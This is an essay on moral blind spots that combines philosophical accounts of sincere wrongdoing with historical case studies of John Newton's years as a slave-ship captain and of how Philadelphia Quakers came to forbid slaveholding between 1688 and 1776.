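# Moral blind spots: how sincere people have done grave wrong without seeing it, and how such errors can be found and corrected

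## What a moral blind spot is

A moral blind spot is a grave wrong that a person or a society commits without seeing that it is wrong, despite caring about acting rightly. Two eighteenth-century men who profited from slavery show how this differs from knowingly doing wrong. In January 1773 the Virginia politician Patrick Henry thanked the Quaker Robert Pleasants for a book against the slave trade. His letter, *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants*, called slavery abominable, admitted that he had bought slaves, and gave the inconvenience of living without them as his reason. "I will not, I cannot justify it," he wrote. John Newton, an English captain who commanded three slaving voyages between 1750 and 1754 and later became a clergyman, had felt no such conflict. "I never had a scruple upon this head at the time," Newton recalled in *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade* (1788), adding that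 no friend had ever suggested one to him.

Henry showed weakness of will, meaning that he did what he believed to be wrong. Newton, if he remembered correctly, was a sincere wrongdoer, someone who does grave wrong while believing that morality permits or requires it. The philosopher Evan Williams had such people in mind when he wrote of "horrific moral blind spots" in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), which defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. Crusaders, inquisitors and slave-owners talked constantly of justice and honour, and Williams found it hard to believe that so many of them were pretending.

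Other states of mind can lead to the same acts. A cynic offers a justification without believing it. A coerced person acts from fear of the penalty for refusing, and may see that the act is wrong. A wilfully ignorant person avoids information because it might show that they are doing wrong, so they already have some suspicion of it. Michele Moody-Adams uses the related term "affected ignorance" for choosing not to know what one can and should know about the wrongness of a practice. Some people do not care about morality at all, or know that an act is wicked and do it without a qualm.

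The philosopher Hugh LaFollette argues in *The Greatest Vice?* that most of us reach for these last two explanations far too quickly. People who claim to be indifferent to morality tend to complain of injustice when somebody harms them. When others accuse them, they usually offer a justification, and they often seem to mean it. This evidence is suggestive, but it can't settle how common sincere wrongdoing is because, as LaFollette grants, anyone accused of something terrible has a motive to produce a justification. Williams says that his view of the crusaders is largely an impression and that he is no historian. Better evidence has to come from the close study of particular people.

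Few people fit only one of these categories. Newton disliked the slave trade while he was in it, though he did not think it wrong. He later wrote of the British public that "inattention and interest prevented, for a time, the evil from being perceived", which seems to combine a blind spot (inattention) with something closer to wilful ignorance (interest). Henry saw the evil plainly, yet he told Pleasants that if abolition proved impossible, lenient treatment was the furthest advance towards justice that slaveholders could make. Believing this presumably made it easier for him to live with what he knew.

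### Three places where judgement can fail

Someone who cares about acting rightly can still go wrong in at least three places.

Some moral blind spots rest on a false belief about the facts. Suppose an innkeeper lets his kitchen boys sleep beside a smoking stove because he believes smoke strengthens the lungs. His principle, that one should look after children's health, is sound. LaFollette thinks a great many historical justifications fail in this way. For example, people who took part in genocide said they were removing a threat. Removing a threat is sometimes a good reason to use force, but the Jews were not threatening Germany.

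A moral blind spot can also come from a false principle. An innkeeper may know that the smoke is harming the boys but believe that a master is entitled to sacrifice his servants' health. More facts about lungs will not change his mind. Williams compares two antisemites who both advocate genocide, one because he thinks death is the proper punishment for rejecting Jesus and the other because he thinks all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation. Williams holds that neither is much guiltier than the other, as both are engaged in the same project. He may be right about guilt, but the difference matters when trying to change their minds, because evidence against the conspiracy might persuade the second man but would not affect the first man's belief.

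Factual and moral errors are hard to separate in practice. LaFollette lists the belief that African Americans were "sub-human" among the factual errors, but to call people sub-human is to rank them as well as describe them, and those who wanted to keep the ranking could go on finding descriptions to support it.

The remaining place is perception. An innkeeper believes that nobody may harm a child, knows what smoke does, and has never thought of the boys by the stove as children whom he is harming. He holds no false belief that a critic could point to. In *Moral Literacy*, the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman (1997) explains how this can happen by comparing moral competence with reading. She defines moral literacy as a basic, learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge in judgement and action. Knowing facts is not enough for it, just as someone who can name and date the great operas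 but cannot hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. In earlier work she used the term "rules of moral salience" for the socially taught rules by which people recognise which features of a situation need moral judgement, so a person who never learned that a certain feature matters will not stop to consider it.

Societies teach these rules and can teach them badly. Herman points out that people absorb the values around them, some of which come from unjust institutions, and may reach adulthood with values that don't suit the moral tasks they will face. In her example, the accepted rules say that giving to an organised charity expresses moral concern but giving spare change to a beggar does not. People can defend this distinction by citing efficiency or the state of public spaces. Herman argues that such reasons will sometimes be rationalisations for a distinction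 that originally came from wealth, power or status. Someone raised on the rule would not feel guilty about walking past the beggar.

Perception can also fail for reasons that have little to do with upbringing. LaFollette recounts how a friend asked whether he would be at a professional meeting, because the friend wanted to talk. LaFollette said he was too busy and did not wonder why the friend had asked. He had every principle he needed, but he did not know that his friend was dying, which he would have learned by asking one question.

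### What it means to call such beliefs mistaken

Calling a slave trader's moral belief mistaken assumes that it fails to meet some standard other than his own opinion at the time. Moral realists hold that this standard exists whatever anybody thinks, so a moral belief can misrepresent it, much as a belief about grass can get its colour wrong. Williams explicitly assumes realism and supposes that non-realists will deny that a whole society can be unknowingly guilty. Some anti-realists need not deny it. Expressivists hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and does not represent a moral reality. In *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, Graham Bex-Priestley (2018) explains how one expressivist, Simon Blackburn, still allows for moral error. On Blackburn's account, a person who thinks her moral opinion might be mistaken is acknowledging that she might give it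 up if she became better informed or more sensitive, mature, imaginative or coherent. When she calls the trader mistaken, she is disapproving of the trade and siding with the improved point of view from which he would disapprove of it too.

The expressivist reading has difficulty with errors that no such improvement would remove. One example is a Caligula whose beliefs and desires fit together perfectly, who thinks that torturing people is the thing to do, and who would still think so after every change he counted as an improvement. Everyone else can say that he is wrong, but Andy Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that an expressivist cannot coherently suspect that she is in his position. For her, calling her own judgement mistaken means saying that some improvement would change it, so she cannot also think that no improvement would. She therefore has a guarantee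 against deep error that she denies to other people, which looks smug. Blackburn answers by distinguishing what a person would recognise as an improvement from what really is one. Bex-Priestley thinks that this answer fails but that the guarantee is harmless, while Will Gamester (2021) defends a version of expressivism that he says allows for one's own fallibility.

This dispute makes little difference to the historical cases, because a modern critic judges Newton or a Nazi official in the third person, where both camps can speak of error. The camps do differ over explanation. Blackburn calls his position quasi-realism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, quasi-realists deny that moral facts explain anything, so only a realist can add that people turned against slavery partly because it was wrong.

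### Why sincerity is hard to establish

Whether a wrongdoer was sincere depends on what they believed at the time. They are best placed to know this, but they usually have a reason to misrepresent it. Twenty years after the killings in Cambodia, Pol Pot, whose government had carried them out, told an interviewer that his conscience was clear, which he could easily have said even if it were false.

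Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, gave two accounts of himself. In 1957, while hiding in Argentina, he talked at length to Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist and Nazi sympathiser, for a book that was to appear after Eichmann's death. He presented himself as an idealist and said he would have been content had the Nazis killed all 10.3 million Jews. At his trial in Jerusalem four years later, he claimed he had merely followed orders. The chapter *Eichmann's Approach During His Interviews and Trial* (2025) treats the Argentine version as the more candid. There is a good case for this, since a defendant facing execution has a strong reason to play down his role. But the chapter also describes the Eichmann of the interviews as a man who had lost his importance, craved attention and was talking to admirers, so he had reasons to exaggerate his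 role there. He admitted to organising the transports in both accounts, despite the very different audiences, so that admission deserves more trust than either description of himself.

The historian Christopher Browning proposed four tests for perpetrators' testimony, which Eline Reinhoud (2019) summarises in *Browning, Christopher R. "Perpetrator Testimony" in Collected Memories*. The tests are whether a statement serves the speaker's interest, whether it contains unusually vivid visual detail, whether it is possible given what other sources establish, and whether it is probable, with other sources to support it. Browning used them to argue that Eichmann probably told the truth about when he first learned of Hitler's order to exterminate the Jews, but he agreed that perpetrator testimony alone is not enough. The tests work better for events than for beliefs. A man may remember the room where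 he received an order, but having had no scruples gives him no scene to describe, so judging his sincerity depends mostly on his interests and on agreement with other evidence.

Honest people can also misremember their own conduct. Ryan Carlson, Michel André Maréchal and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,190 people for *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (2020). Participants made five decisions about how to split money with anonymous partners, then took a surprise test of how much they had given and were paid for accuracy. In four of the experiments, they were also asked how much they thought was fair to give. Those who had given less than their own standard remembered being more generous than they were, while those who had met their standard showed no such bias, even when the standard was low.

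Two results count against the explanation that people with hazy memories simply guess that they did what they think fair. Such guessing would have led participants who gave more than their standard to remember giving less than they had, but they did not. The flattering error also disappeared when the researchers dictated the amounts, so that participants no longer felt responsible for them.

A repentant wrongdoer judges old conduct by a new standard and finds that it falls short. The participants who misremembered were in roughly the same position. The experiments involved small sums and a short delay, so applying their results to atrocities remembered over decades is a guess, though a reasonable one. Newton himself warned that after more than thirty-three years he could not always tell what he had seen from what he had only heard.

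For these reasons, diaries, letters and speeches from the time are better evidence than anything said afterwards. The people who produced them did not yet know how the world would judge them, though they did have audiences. Henry confessed to a man who had just sent him an antislavery book, and may have made his shame sound a little more admirable than it was. Where nothing from the time survives, an earlier recollection is better than a later one. In *John Newton's autobiography written in the form of letters to a friend*, Newton had already written that he "never had the least scruple" about the lawfulness of the trade. Other letters in the series, which Grace Gems reprints as *Through many dangers*, are dated January 1763. That is some nine years after his last voyage but a quarter of a century before his public confession, and he had far less reason to excuse himself then than he did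 later.

### Five questions to ask of each case

Sorting a blind spot from its neighbours, and finding where the judgement failed, takes answers to five questions.

1. What did they believe? Here the words they used at the time matter most, along with whether those words concerned facts, principles or neither.
2. What did they see? A captain who watched people in irons every day cannot plead the ignorance of someone who only bought the sugar.
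3. Who objected? If somebody within earshot called the practice wrong, then the thought was available, and the failure to take it up needs explaining. Newton's remark that no friend ever raised the matter is a claim that historians can check.
4. What did they stand to lose by seeing the wrong? It might be income, rank, a faith, or the belief that they had led a decent life. The larger the stake, the more seriously one has to take wilful ignorance as a rival explanation.
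5. What changed their minds, if anything did? A new fact, an argument, a friend's reproach and the end of a salary are very different causes, and somebody who hopes to find errors of their own would want to know which of them did the work.

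## John Newton, a devout captain in the slave trade

Newton became religious before he commanded a slave ship. In 1748, aged twenty-two, he was sailing home from West Africa in the *Greyhound* when a storm nearly sank her, and he took his survival as God's work. Before that voyage, he had lived for about eighteen months on the African coast, half-starved and almost naked, under a slave trader and the trader's African mistress. He later called himself a captive and a slave in all but name during that time. Soon after the storm, he went back to Africa as mate of the slave ship *Brownlow*. He then commanded one voyage in the *Duke of Argyle* and two in the *African*.

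Illness ended this career. In November 1754, two days before he was to sail again, Newton had a fit that left him unconscious for about an hour. His doctors advised against the voyage, and he gave up the command. Marylynn Rouse writes in *John Newton (1725–1807)* that he became a customs officer in Liverpool in 1755, a clergyman at Olney in Buckinghamshire in 1764, and rector of a London parish by 1780. He published his confession in January 1788.

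### What his conscience asked of him

Newton did have a conscience in those years. In the 1788 pamphlet, he wrote that he had thought of the trade as the life Providence had allotted him, and that his one moral concern was to treat the captives "with as much humanity as a regard to my own safety would admit".

The condition at the end left little room for humanity. Sometimes fewer than ten fit sailors had to guard more than two hundred people, whom they expected to rebel at the first chance. The crew therefore chained the men in pairs, hand and foot, sometimes for nine or ten months. Even in 1788 Newton called these precautions "no more than necessary". If a ship was going to carry captives at all, he was probably right. But as a captain he had considered only whether the voyage required each measure, not whether the voyage itself was wrong.

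He had said much the same in his autobiography of 1764, which Bible Truth Publishers reprints. He recalled captaining a slaver as a "genteel employment", but he thought of himself as "a sort of gaoler or turnkey". The chains and bolts sometimes shocked him, and he prayed for "a more humane calling". In the same prayer he asked for more religious company and shorter absences from home, so he seems to have counted the chains among the hardships of the job. A gaoler normally holds people whom somebody else has lawfully condemned, so the comparison assumed that the captives were lawfully held, which was what Newton most needed to question. He may have had some grounds for it, since he still believed in 1788 that many captives from the Sherbro district were convicts under local law. But he thought that most captives came from further inland, and that wars were the main source of the trade.

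Newton had strong scruples about other matters. Before his last voyage he met a former shipmate whom he had once talked out of Christianity, and he took the man along, hoping to restore his faith. When that failed, Newton bought a small vessel on the African coast, loaded it with goods and sent his friend to trade on the ship's behalf. The friend soon died of a fever. Newton grieved over the faith he had destroyed, but in the autobiography he expressed no regret about the trading he had sent the man to do.

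### What he saw and what he ordered

Newton's claim to have been humane can be checked against the journal he kept as captain. The extracts used here cover the *Duke of Argyle*'s crossing to Antigua in the summer of 1751. The fullest are in *Slavery*, a selection of documents from Broadview Press, and *John Newton, Slave Trader*, on the website Awesome Stories, adds several more entries.

On 26 May Newton discovered, "by the favour of Providence", that nearly twenty men had broken their irons and were planning to revolt. He punished six ringleaders the next day. On 28 June he discovered a second plot and found knives, stones, shot and a chisel. Boys had supplied the tools, and he put them in irons "and slightly in the thumbscrews to urge them to a full confession". The next day he punished six men and put four of them in collars. Between these entries he recorded deaths by number: a boy,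 No. 86, a man, No. 84, a girl, No. 92. He wrote of a woman, No. 47, that "she has not been properly alive since she first came on board". A sick man jumped into the sea and died soon after the crew pulled him out.

The pamphlet also discusses thumbscrews. Newton called them "a dreadful engine" and said he had seen captives in agony under them for hours, perhaps days. He did not say that he had used them himself, or used them on children. Someone who had only the pamphlet would take him for a horrified witness of other captains' cruelty. He wrote of the trade's power to harden the heart, "I would, willingly, except myself." He may have forgotten the boys, much as the participants in the experiments by Carlson and colleagues misremembered their own stinginess, or he may have been ashamed to mention them. He could consult old papers, since he had the journal of his voyage as mate in front of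 him as he wrote and took from it the figure of sixty-two deaths among the 218 captives who left the coast.

But the journal also supports part of his account. On 24 June a sailor, William Cooney, raped a pregnant captive in view of the quarterdeck, and Newton put him in irons. He wrote that he would blame Cooney if anything happened to the woman. By Newton's later account, many captains allowed such assaults, so he did show some of the humanity he claimed. He identified the woman only as number 83, however, and his remark that he was determined to keep the sailors "quiet if possible" suggests that he was also thinking of discipline.

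Ignorance of the facts can't explain much here, because Newton already knew when he wrote these entries how the captives lived and died, and what they would risk to get free. In Antigua that year, a planter told him that the estates had compared the cost of giving slaves moderate work and enough food with the cost of working them to death and buying replacements, and had found the second method cheaper. Between 1751 and 1788, Newton changed how he described these facts. In the journal, he wrote that captives who planned a revolt had "mischief in their heads". In the pamphlet, he called such people "patriots", and the informer who betrayed them a "traitor to the cause of liberty".

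Newton also wrote to his wife on the same voyage, but the captives scarcely appear in his collected letters to her, *John Newton's Letters*. He mentions their noise as a distraction, and remarks at one point that there were too few on board to cause trouble. In March 1751, while buying slaves on the coast, he described how other captains teased him for being "a slave to one woman". He replied that some of them were slaves to a hundred, and compared them to madmen in Bedlam who mistake their chains for gold ornaments. Nothing suggests that he connected these remarks with the people he was buying.

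Newton chose these extracts himself decades later and left out most of the material, so his editing may explain some of the silence. But by then he was calling the trade an "iniquitous employment", and an early sign of unease would have reflected well on him.

### Objections within his reach

Newton said that no friend ever raised a moral doubt about the slave trade with him. This is hard to prove, but other evidence is consistent with it. His autobiography went through many editions, and Rouse reports that none of its readers criticised him for having traded in slaves. The trade had strong support in the towns where he worked. Liverpool sent out 43 per cent of British slave ships between 1741 and 1750, according to the archive publisher Microform Digital. Recovered Histories' *Pro-Slavery Lobby* quotes a Bristol merchant who had called the trade in people "the best traffic the kingdom hath".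 In *Mutiny on the Ferrers Galley*, an extract from his 1734 book, another slave captain, William Snelgrave, described a revolt on board without criticising the trade.

A few criticisms of slavery and the slave trade were in print by 1750. The Puritan minister Richard Baxter had written in *A Christian Directory* (1673) that seizing innocent Africans to sell them was among the worst kinds of theft. Montesquieu had mocked the usual defences of African slavery in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), and some American Quakers had published attacks on slaveholding. More criticisms followed. J. Philmore's *Two dialogues on the man-trade*, which ends with an address to the merchants in the Guinea trade, came out in London in 1760. In 1762 the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet's *A short account of that part of Africa, inhabited by the Negroes* quoted the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson, the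 London minister James Foster and the lawyer George Wallace. All three passages had appeared after Newton first took command.

Newton may have come across some of these books at sea, since he was a keen reader who quoted Addison and Pliny to his wife. He is most likely to have known Baxter's work, because his mother had been a Dissenter, but she died when he was a small boy. The works he remembered reading between voyages were devotional. Even Baxter's argument might not have stopped him, since it was aimed at people who seized the innocent, and Newton could tell himself that he was buying convicts and prisoners of war.

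The plainest objections came from Africans. Newton wrote that captives were always planning to revolt, and he spent much of his time preventing it. When he accused African traders of dishonesty, those who could prove their innocence would answer, "What! do you think I am a White Man?" He heard these objections in the 1750s and recorded them in 1788, yet he still said that nobody had suggested a scruple to him. He was speaking only of friends, and did not count the Africans who objected as moral critics.

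### "Inattention and interest"

In the pamphlet Newton blamed "inattention and interest" for the nation's blindness, and thought the same might apply to him. Inattention explains less than interest does. He watched the captives closely because he expected a revolt, but he looked only for signs of danger and disease. In a later passage he gave the causes as "Custom, example, and interest", which better explain why he saw nothing else.

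Newton had a financial stake in the trade, though he never grew rich by it. He told his wife in a letter that he had left Africa in the *Greyhound* meaning never to return, but the hope of marrying her changed his mind. When they married in February 1750, she had no fortune, and he had "no other dependence" than a promise from the Liverpool merchant Joseph Manesty to give him a ship. Calling the trade wrong would have meant giving up the income they depended on.

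Someone with such a stake might see the wrong and carry on, as Patrick Henry and Thomas Jefferson did. Henry admitted in a letter to Robert Pleasants that he could not justify owning slaves, but he continued to own them. Jefferson wrote of slavery in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), "I tremble for my country when I reflect that God is just." He owned more than six hundred people in the course of his life and freed very few. Newton's stake seems instead to have kept him from judging the trade at all. Nothing he is known to have written between 1750 and 1754 resembles Henry's letter.

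The two failures call for different remedies. Newton might have learned something new from an antislavery book, while Henry would have learned little from another one. Newton wrote that if he had thought of the trade then as he did later, "no considerations would have induced me to continue in it". This is hard to accept on his word alone, because Henry and Jefferson admitted a great deal about the wrongs of slavery and still kept their slaves, and Newton never had to choose between his conscience and his command.

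### From 1754 to 1788

It is uncertain how long Newton's blind spot lasted. The historian John Coffey (2022), in *‘I was an Eye-witness’*, argues that Newton probably wrote an anonymous confession by a Liverpool slave trader that Benezet printed in 1762. Events in it closely match the *Brownlow*'s voyage of 1748–49, and Derek Martin, in *A lecture by Professor John Coffey*, adds that Coffey found similarities of style. If Coffey is right, Newton saw the wrong within eight years of leaving the sea, yet his 1764 autobiography described the trade only as disagreeable. His public silence over the next two decades would then look more like Henry's failure than like his own earlier one. Newton also had reason to keep quiet. The Cowper and Newton Museum's *John Newton, Tide Surveyor, and the boarding of the Betty* explains that his customs post was found for him by Manesty, who owned the ship Newton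 was about to take to Africa in 1754. He therefore still depended on a slave merchant after he stopped being a captain.

Sources disagree about when Newton wrote the "Custom, example, and interest" passage, in which he calls the trade vile. *Two Curates, Two Baptists, and a Poet*, an article on Olney's abolitionists, dates it to 1763, while Rouse places it in the *Letters to a Wife* of 1793. Rouse's date fits better with the mildness of the autobiography.

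Newton's circle changed a great deal in these years. At Olney he knew Moravians who worked as missionaries among West Indian slaves, and a friend showed him letters from the African-American poet Phillis Wheatley. In 1772 he received James Gronniosaw, a former slave, as "a singular instance of the Sovereignty and Providence of God", and helped him promote his life story. The politician William Wilberforce sought Newton's advice in 1785. By 1787 an organised campaign against the slave trade had begun, and a printer near Newton's church was asking for material. Newton's pamphlet appeared within three months, and the campaign had 3,000 more copies printed and sent one to every member of both Houses of Parliament.

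Newton credited the nation's change of mind to the "undeniable evidence" that writers had recently published. That may explain the change in people who had only bought the sugar, but it can't fully explain his own, because he had buried sixty-two captives on a single crossing. His new acquaintances could offer him another way of seeing what he remembered, and by 1788 he could also accept it without losing his livelihood. "No one can have less interest in it, than I have at present," he wrote. We can't separate these two influences using the surviving evidence.

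Personal piety had not been enough because Newton used it to interpret events in the trade, never to judge the trade itself. He thanked Providence for exposing the captives' plots, and saw his dislike of the work as a cross to bear patiently. When he first felt himself a sinner, he put blasphemy first among his sins. Over about six years he read the Bible "over and over", including the command to treat others as one would wish to be treated, which he later printed on the pamphlet's title page. Other clergymen read the same Bible and concluded that slavery was permissible. One of them, Raymund Harris of Liverpool, published a scriptural defence of slavery in the year of Newton's confession.

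No one with religious authority over Newton asked how he earned his living. On his last voyage he spent almost every evening for a month at St Christopher's with a devout London captain, who taught him about grace, public prayer and the controversies of the day. Newton did not list the slave trade among the subjects they discussed. In 1758, four years after that voyage, the Quakers of Philadelphia forbade their members to buy or sell slaves.

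## How the Quakers came to forbid slaveholding

The Quakers, or Religious Society of Friends, are one of the clearest cases of a community correcting its own grave wrong. They were a Protestant movement that began in England around 1650. They refused to fight and had no formal ministers, and any of them could speak at worship if the spirit moved them. William Penn, a Quaker, founded Pennsylvania in 1681, and Quakers dominated its government until 1756. Many of them bought slaves. In 1688, seventy years before the decision of 1758, four Quakers asked for something like it and received no answer. By 1776, the Quakers were prepared to expel any member who refused to free a slave.

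Quakers conducted their business through a hierarchy of meetings. Monthly meetings handled most local matters, quarterly meetings supervised them, and Philadelphia Yearly Meeting made the rules for Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Meetings sought unity instead of voting, so members who disliked a proposal could delay it for a long time.

### The protest of 1688

In April 1688 Gerret Hendricks, Derick op de Graeff, Francis Daniel Pastorius and Abraham op de Graeff, of a Dutch and German settlement near Philadelphia, wrote the *Germantown Protest* against "the traffic of men-body". They asked whether any reader would agree to be sold, or kept as a slave for life. People at sea were terrified that a strange ship might be Turkish and carry them off to slavery, and the four men thought that Christians who bought Africans behaved worse than the Turks. They argued that buying a stolen man was no better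 than stealing him. They also asked whether Quaker masters, who were pacifists, would take up the sword if their slaves fought for freedom. They challenged anyone who thought slavery right to explain how Christians came to have such a liberty, since nobody had yet done so.

Nobody did so then either. The monthly meeting found the matter "so weighty that we think it not expedient for us to meddle". Mueller's *Protest, 1688* reports that the quarterly meeting also thought it too weighty, and that the Yearly Meeting declined to give "a positive judgment" because slavery had "so general a relation to many other parts". Friends Journal's *Slavery in the Quaker World* treats this as a rejection, which it was in effect, though the meeting never called slavery lawful. The protest then disappeared. When Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony* came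 out in 1843, its compilers feared that the paper no longer existed, but it turned up the following year.

The argument predated 1688. In 1671 George Fox, the movement's founder, told slaveholders in Barbados to treat their slaves gently and to free them after a term of years, perhaps thirty. His companion William Edmundson soon went further in a letter to Quakers in Maryland and Virginia, asking which of them would want to be enslaved without hope of release.

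### Half a century of cautions

The Yearly Meeting first gave advice on slaveholding in 1696. One of the papers submitted to it came from Cadwalader Morgan, a Welsh minister who had considered buying a slave so he would have more time for meetings. He worried that the man might run away or assault a woman in the household, and after waiting for divine guidance he concluded that he was not free to buy anyone. The meeting advised members not to encourage importing more slaves, and to bring the slaves they already had to worship.

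Most of the later pressure came from Chester, the quarterly meeting south of Philadelphia, which raised the matter in 1711, 1715, 1716 and 1729. The Yearly Meeting gave way gradually. In 1715 it told local meetings to deal with members who imported slaves, but it also told everyone to "forbear judging or reflecting on one another" for keeping them. In 1716 it asked members to avoid buying newly imported slaves so as not to offend those who objected, adding that this was "only caution and not censure". Chester replied in 1729 that if members could not import slaves, it seemed just as reasonable to stop them buying slaves whom others had imported. Hendricks and his friends had made much the same point in 1688. After considering the matter for a year, the Yearly Meeting advised members to be "very cautious" of such purchases.

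So the meeting treated importing, buying and keeping slaves as three separate questions, and began with importing, the practice its members could most easily give up. In 1714 it had told London Quakers that it knew of no member who brought slaves out of their own country.

Slaveholding seems to have spread during these decades, although the surviving figures cover different groups of people. Friends Journal's *Slavery in Pennsylvania* reports that under 7 per cent of all Philadelphia families owned slaves between 1682 and 1705. By the 1730s most Philadelphia Quakers owned slaves, as did at least three of the four men who led the community, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of* (2017). Sottile's student paper *The Act of Manumission* gives figures by class that seem to cover the whole city. If they are roughly right, the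 share of slaveholders in the upper class fell from 60 to 50 per cent between 1730 and 1750, while among craftsmen and the middle class it rose from under 36 to over 70 per cent in the two decades before the Seven Years' War, which reached Pennsylvania in the mid-1750s.

### Benjamin Lay and John Woolman

Benjamin Lay, a former sailor just over four feet tall, arrived in Philadelphia in 1732. He had once kept a shop in Barbados, where he saw an enslaved man kill himself rather than submit to another whipping. In Philadelphia he befriended Ralph Sandiford, who had published an attack on slavery without the consent of the Overseers of the Press, the committee that vetted Quaker writings. Sandiford died the next year, ill and distressed, and Lay blamed the Quaker leaders for persecuting him.

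Lay tried to make slavery impossible to ignore. One winter morning he stood outside a meetinghouse with a bare leg in the snow, and when people worried about his health, he answered that they felt nothing for the half-clothed slaves in their own fields. When a slaveholder rose to speak in a meeting, Lay shouted, "There's another negro-master!" In September 1738 he came to the Yearly Meeting at Burlington, New Jersey, carrying under his coat a sword and a hollow book that held a bladder of red juice. He asked how people who professed the Golden Rule could keep slaves, then ran the sword through the book and spattered the slaveholders with the juice before several men carried him out.

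The minutes of that year's Yearly Meeting record the satisfaction of "divers Friends" that there was "so little occasion of offence" over the importing of slaves. Lay does not appear in the official history's account of the 1730s.

Within months, the Quakers expelled Lay, which they call disownment. Kaharas explains in *Benjamin Lay* that the meeting disputed whether he had ever properly been a member. His chief offence was printing *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates*, a book that attacked fellow Quakers, without asking the Overseers. John Kinsey, the clerk of the Yearly Meeting, signed the Overseers' condemnation. Lay had broken the rules, but treating the matter as a breach of them also let the leaders avoid answering his question about the Golden Rule.

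In 1742, the employer of John Woolman of Mount Holly, New Jersey, asked him to write a bill of sale for a black woman. Woolman wrote it despite his unease, then told his employer and the buyer that he believed slavekeeping was inconsistent with Christianity. He admitted that he had written the bill out of weakness of will. In 1746 he travelled about 1,840 miles as a minister and drafted an essay, *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes*. He kept it for years, until his dying father urged him to submit it to the Overseers, who approved it in 1754. According to Kaharas's *1754*, it circulated more widely than any earlier antislavery essay by a Quaker.

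Woolman preferred to speak to slaveholders one at a time, and he took care never to attack another Quaker in public. Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers* recounts that in 1756 a dying neighbour asked him to write a will leaving a slave to one of the neighbour's children. Woolman declined and persuaded the man to free the slave instead. When Woolman stayed with slaveholders on his journeys, he paid the slaves who served him.

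The Yearly Meeting issued its own letter against slavery in 1754. Its authorship is uncertain, since Woolman's editor credits Woolman while the official history names Anthony Benezet. In the letter, the meeting warned that custom and familiarity with evil "have a tendency to bias the judgment, and deprave the mind". Masters who would be horrified to see other couples forced apart did not mind separating enslaved husbands and wives. The meeting said it was making its view more public so "that none may plead ignorance".

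It is hard to say whether Lay or Woolman did more. Benjamin Rush, the Philadelphia physician who wrote Lay's first biography, thought Lay's severity had been necessary to rouse people from their apathy. Woolman's manner suited a body that made decisions by general agreement, and he never gave the leaders an excuse to expel him. Both men based their case on the Golden Rule, but by the time Woolman published his, Quakers had been quarrelling about slavery for a generation, in good part because of Lay.

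### The decisions of 1758 and 1776

Quaker politicians had given up control of Pennsylvania's government in 1756 because they could not wage the war that had broken out on the frontier. In the summer of 1758, before the Yearly Meeting gathered at Burlington, some prominent members bought slaves against its advice. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958) describes how one speaker after another at the meeting proposed delay. Some wanted to act only against future buyers, while others wanted to do nothing and hope that God would open a way later.

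Woolman listened to this in silence, then stood and said, "It is not a time for delay." He warned that if they put friendship or anybody's financial interest before their duty, God might answer them "by terrible things in righteousness".

The meeting agreed that the Golden Rule should lead members to free their slaves and provide for them. It reminded them that fellow colonists were "suffering in captivity" in the war, while no Quaker, so far as it knew, had been killed or captured. If members went on importing, buying or selling slaves, the meeting barred them from its business meetings and refused their donations for the poor, but did not expel them. It appointed Woolman and three colleagues to visit every slaveholder and reason with them, but set no penalty for members who only kept the slaves they already owned. When Lay, then in his seventies, heard the news, he said, "I can now die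 in peace." He died the following February.

The visits went on for years. By 1774 the meeting had, by its own account, largely ended slave trading among its members while disowning few of them. That year it ruled that members could lose their membership even for giving a slave away. In 1776 it told monthly meetings to disown any owner who, after further persuasion, still refused to sign papers freeing their slaves.

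According to Friends Journal's article on the 1758 meeting, no slaveholder remained in the Yearly Meeting twenty years later. This may be slightly overstated. Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project* describes documents for 339 people whom families in the Yearly Meeting freed between 1765 and 1790, so some seem to have been freed well after the ban.

### Why it took so long, and why it happened

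The Quakers had a great advantage over John Newton, whose religious friends never asked him about his trade. A local Quaker meeting could send a complaint to the meeting above it, which had to record some kind of answer. The Chester meeting failed three times and could still raise its complaint again. From 1743 the Yearly Meeting also required its local bodies to report every year on whether members were importing slaves or buying imported ones. This was added to a standing list of questions about attendance at worship, temperance and the care of the poor. In Barbara Herman's terms, the meeting was teaching a new rule of moral salience, because a Quaker who bought a slave now knew that somebody would ask about it.

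Travelling ministers carried the issue from one district to another. Woolman had seen slavery in the South just before the 1758 meeting, and he could talk to a slaveholder at home, with no audience to impress. The leadership also changed. Lay had called the elders "old rusty Candlesticks" who should give up their places, and Smithsonian magazine describes the dispute of the 1730s as partly a struggle between generations. Kinsey died in 1750, four years before the Overseers approved Woolman's essay.

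The war then made the old argument stronger. Hendricks and his friends had asked readers to imagine being captured by the Turks, and in 1758 Quakers had neighbours who were captives. Many Quakers also believed that God was punishing them for their worldliness, which made delay look dangerous as well as wrong. Because they had lost political office, they had more reason to examine their own community and fewer public duties to distract them.

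The same institutions caused much of the delay. Some of the leaders who judged slaveholding were slaveholders themselves, and the search for unity let them stall. In 1712 the Yearly Meeting told London Quakers that the matter was "too weighty to come to a full conclusion", and asked them to consult Quakers in other colonies, where members owned more slaves. *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* (2026), a conference paper on Quaker readings of the Bible, puts much of the blame on the Overseers, who from 1718 reviewed manuscripts before publication for anything likely to cause contention, as an argument that slaveholders were sinning was bound to do. Each early decision also came with advice to treat slaves kindly. That advice may have helped some slaves, but like Newton's rule of humanity, it also let owners feel that they had done their duty.

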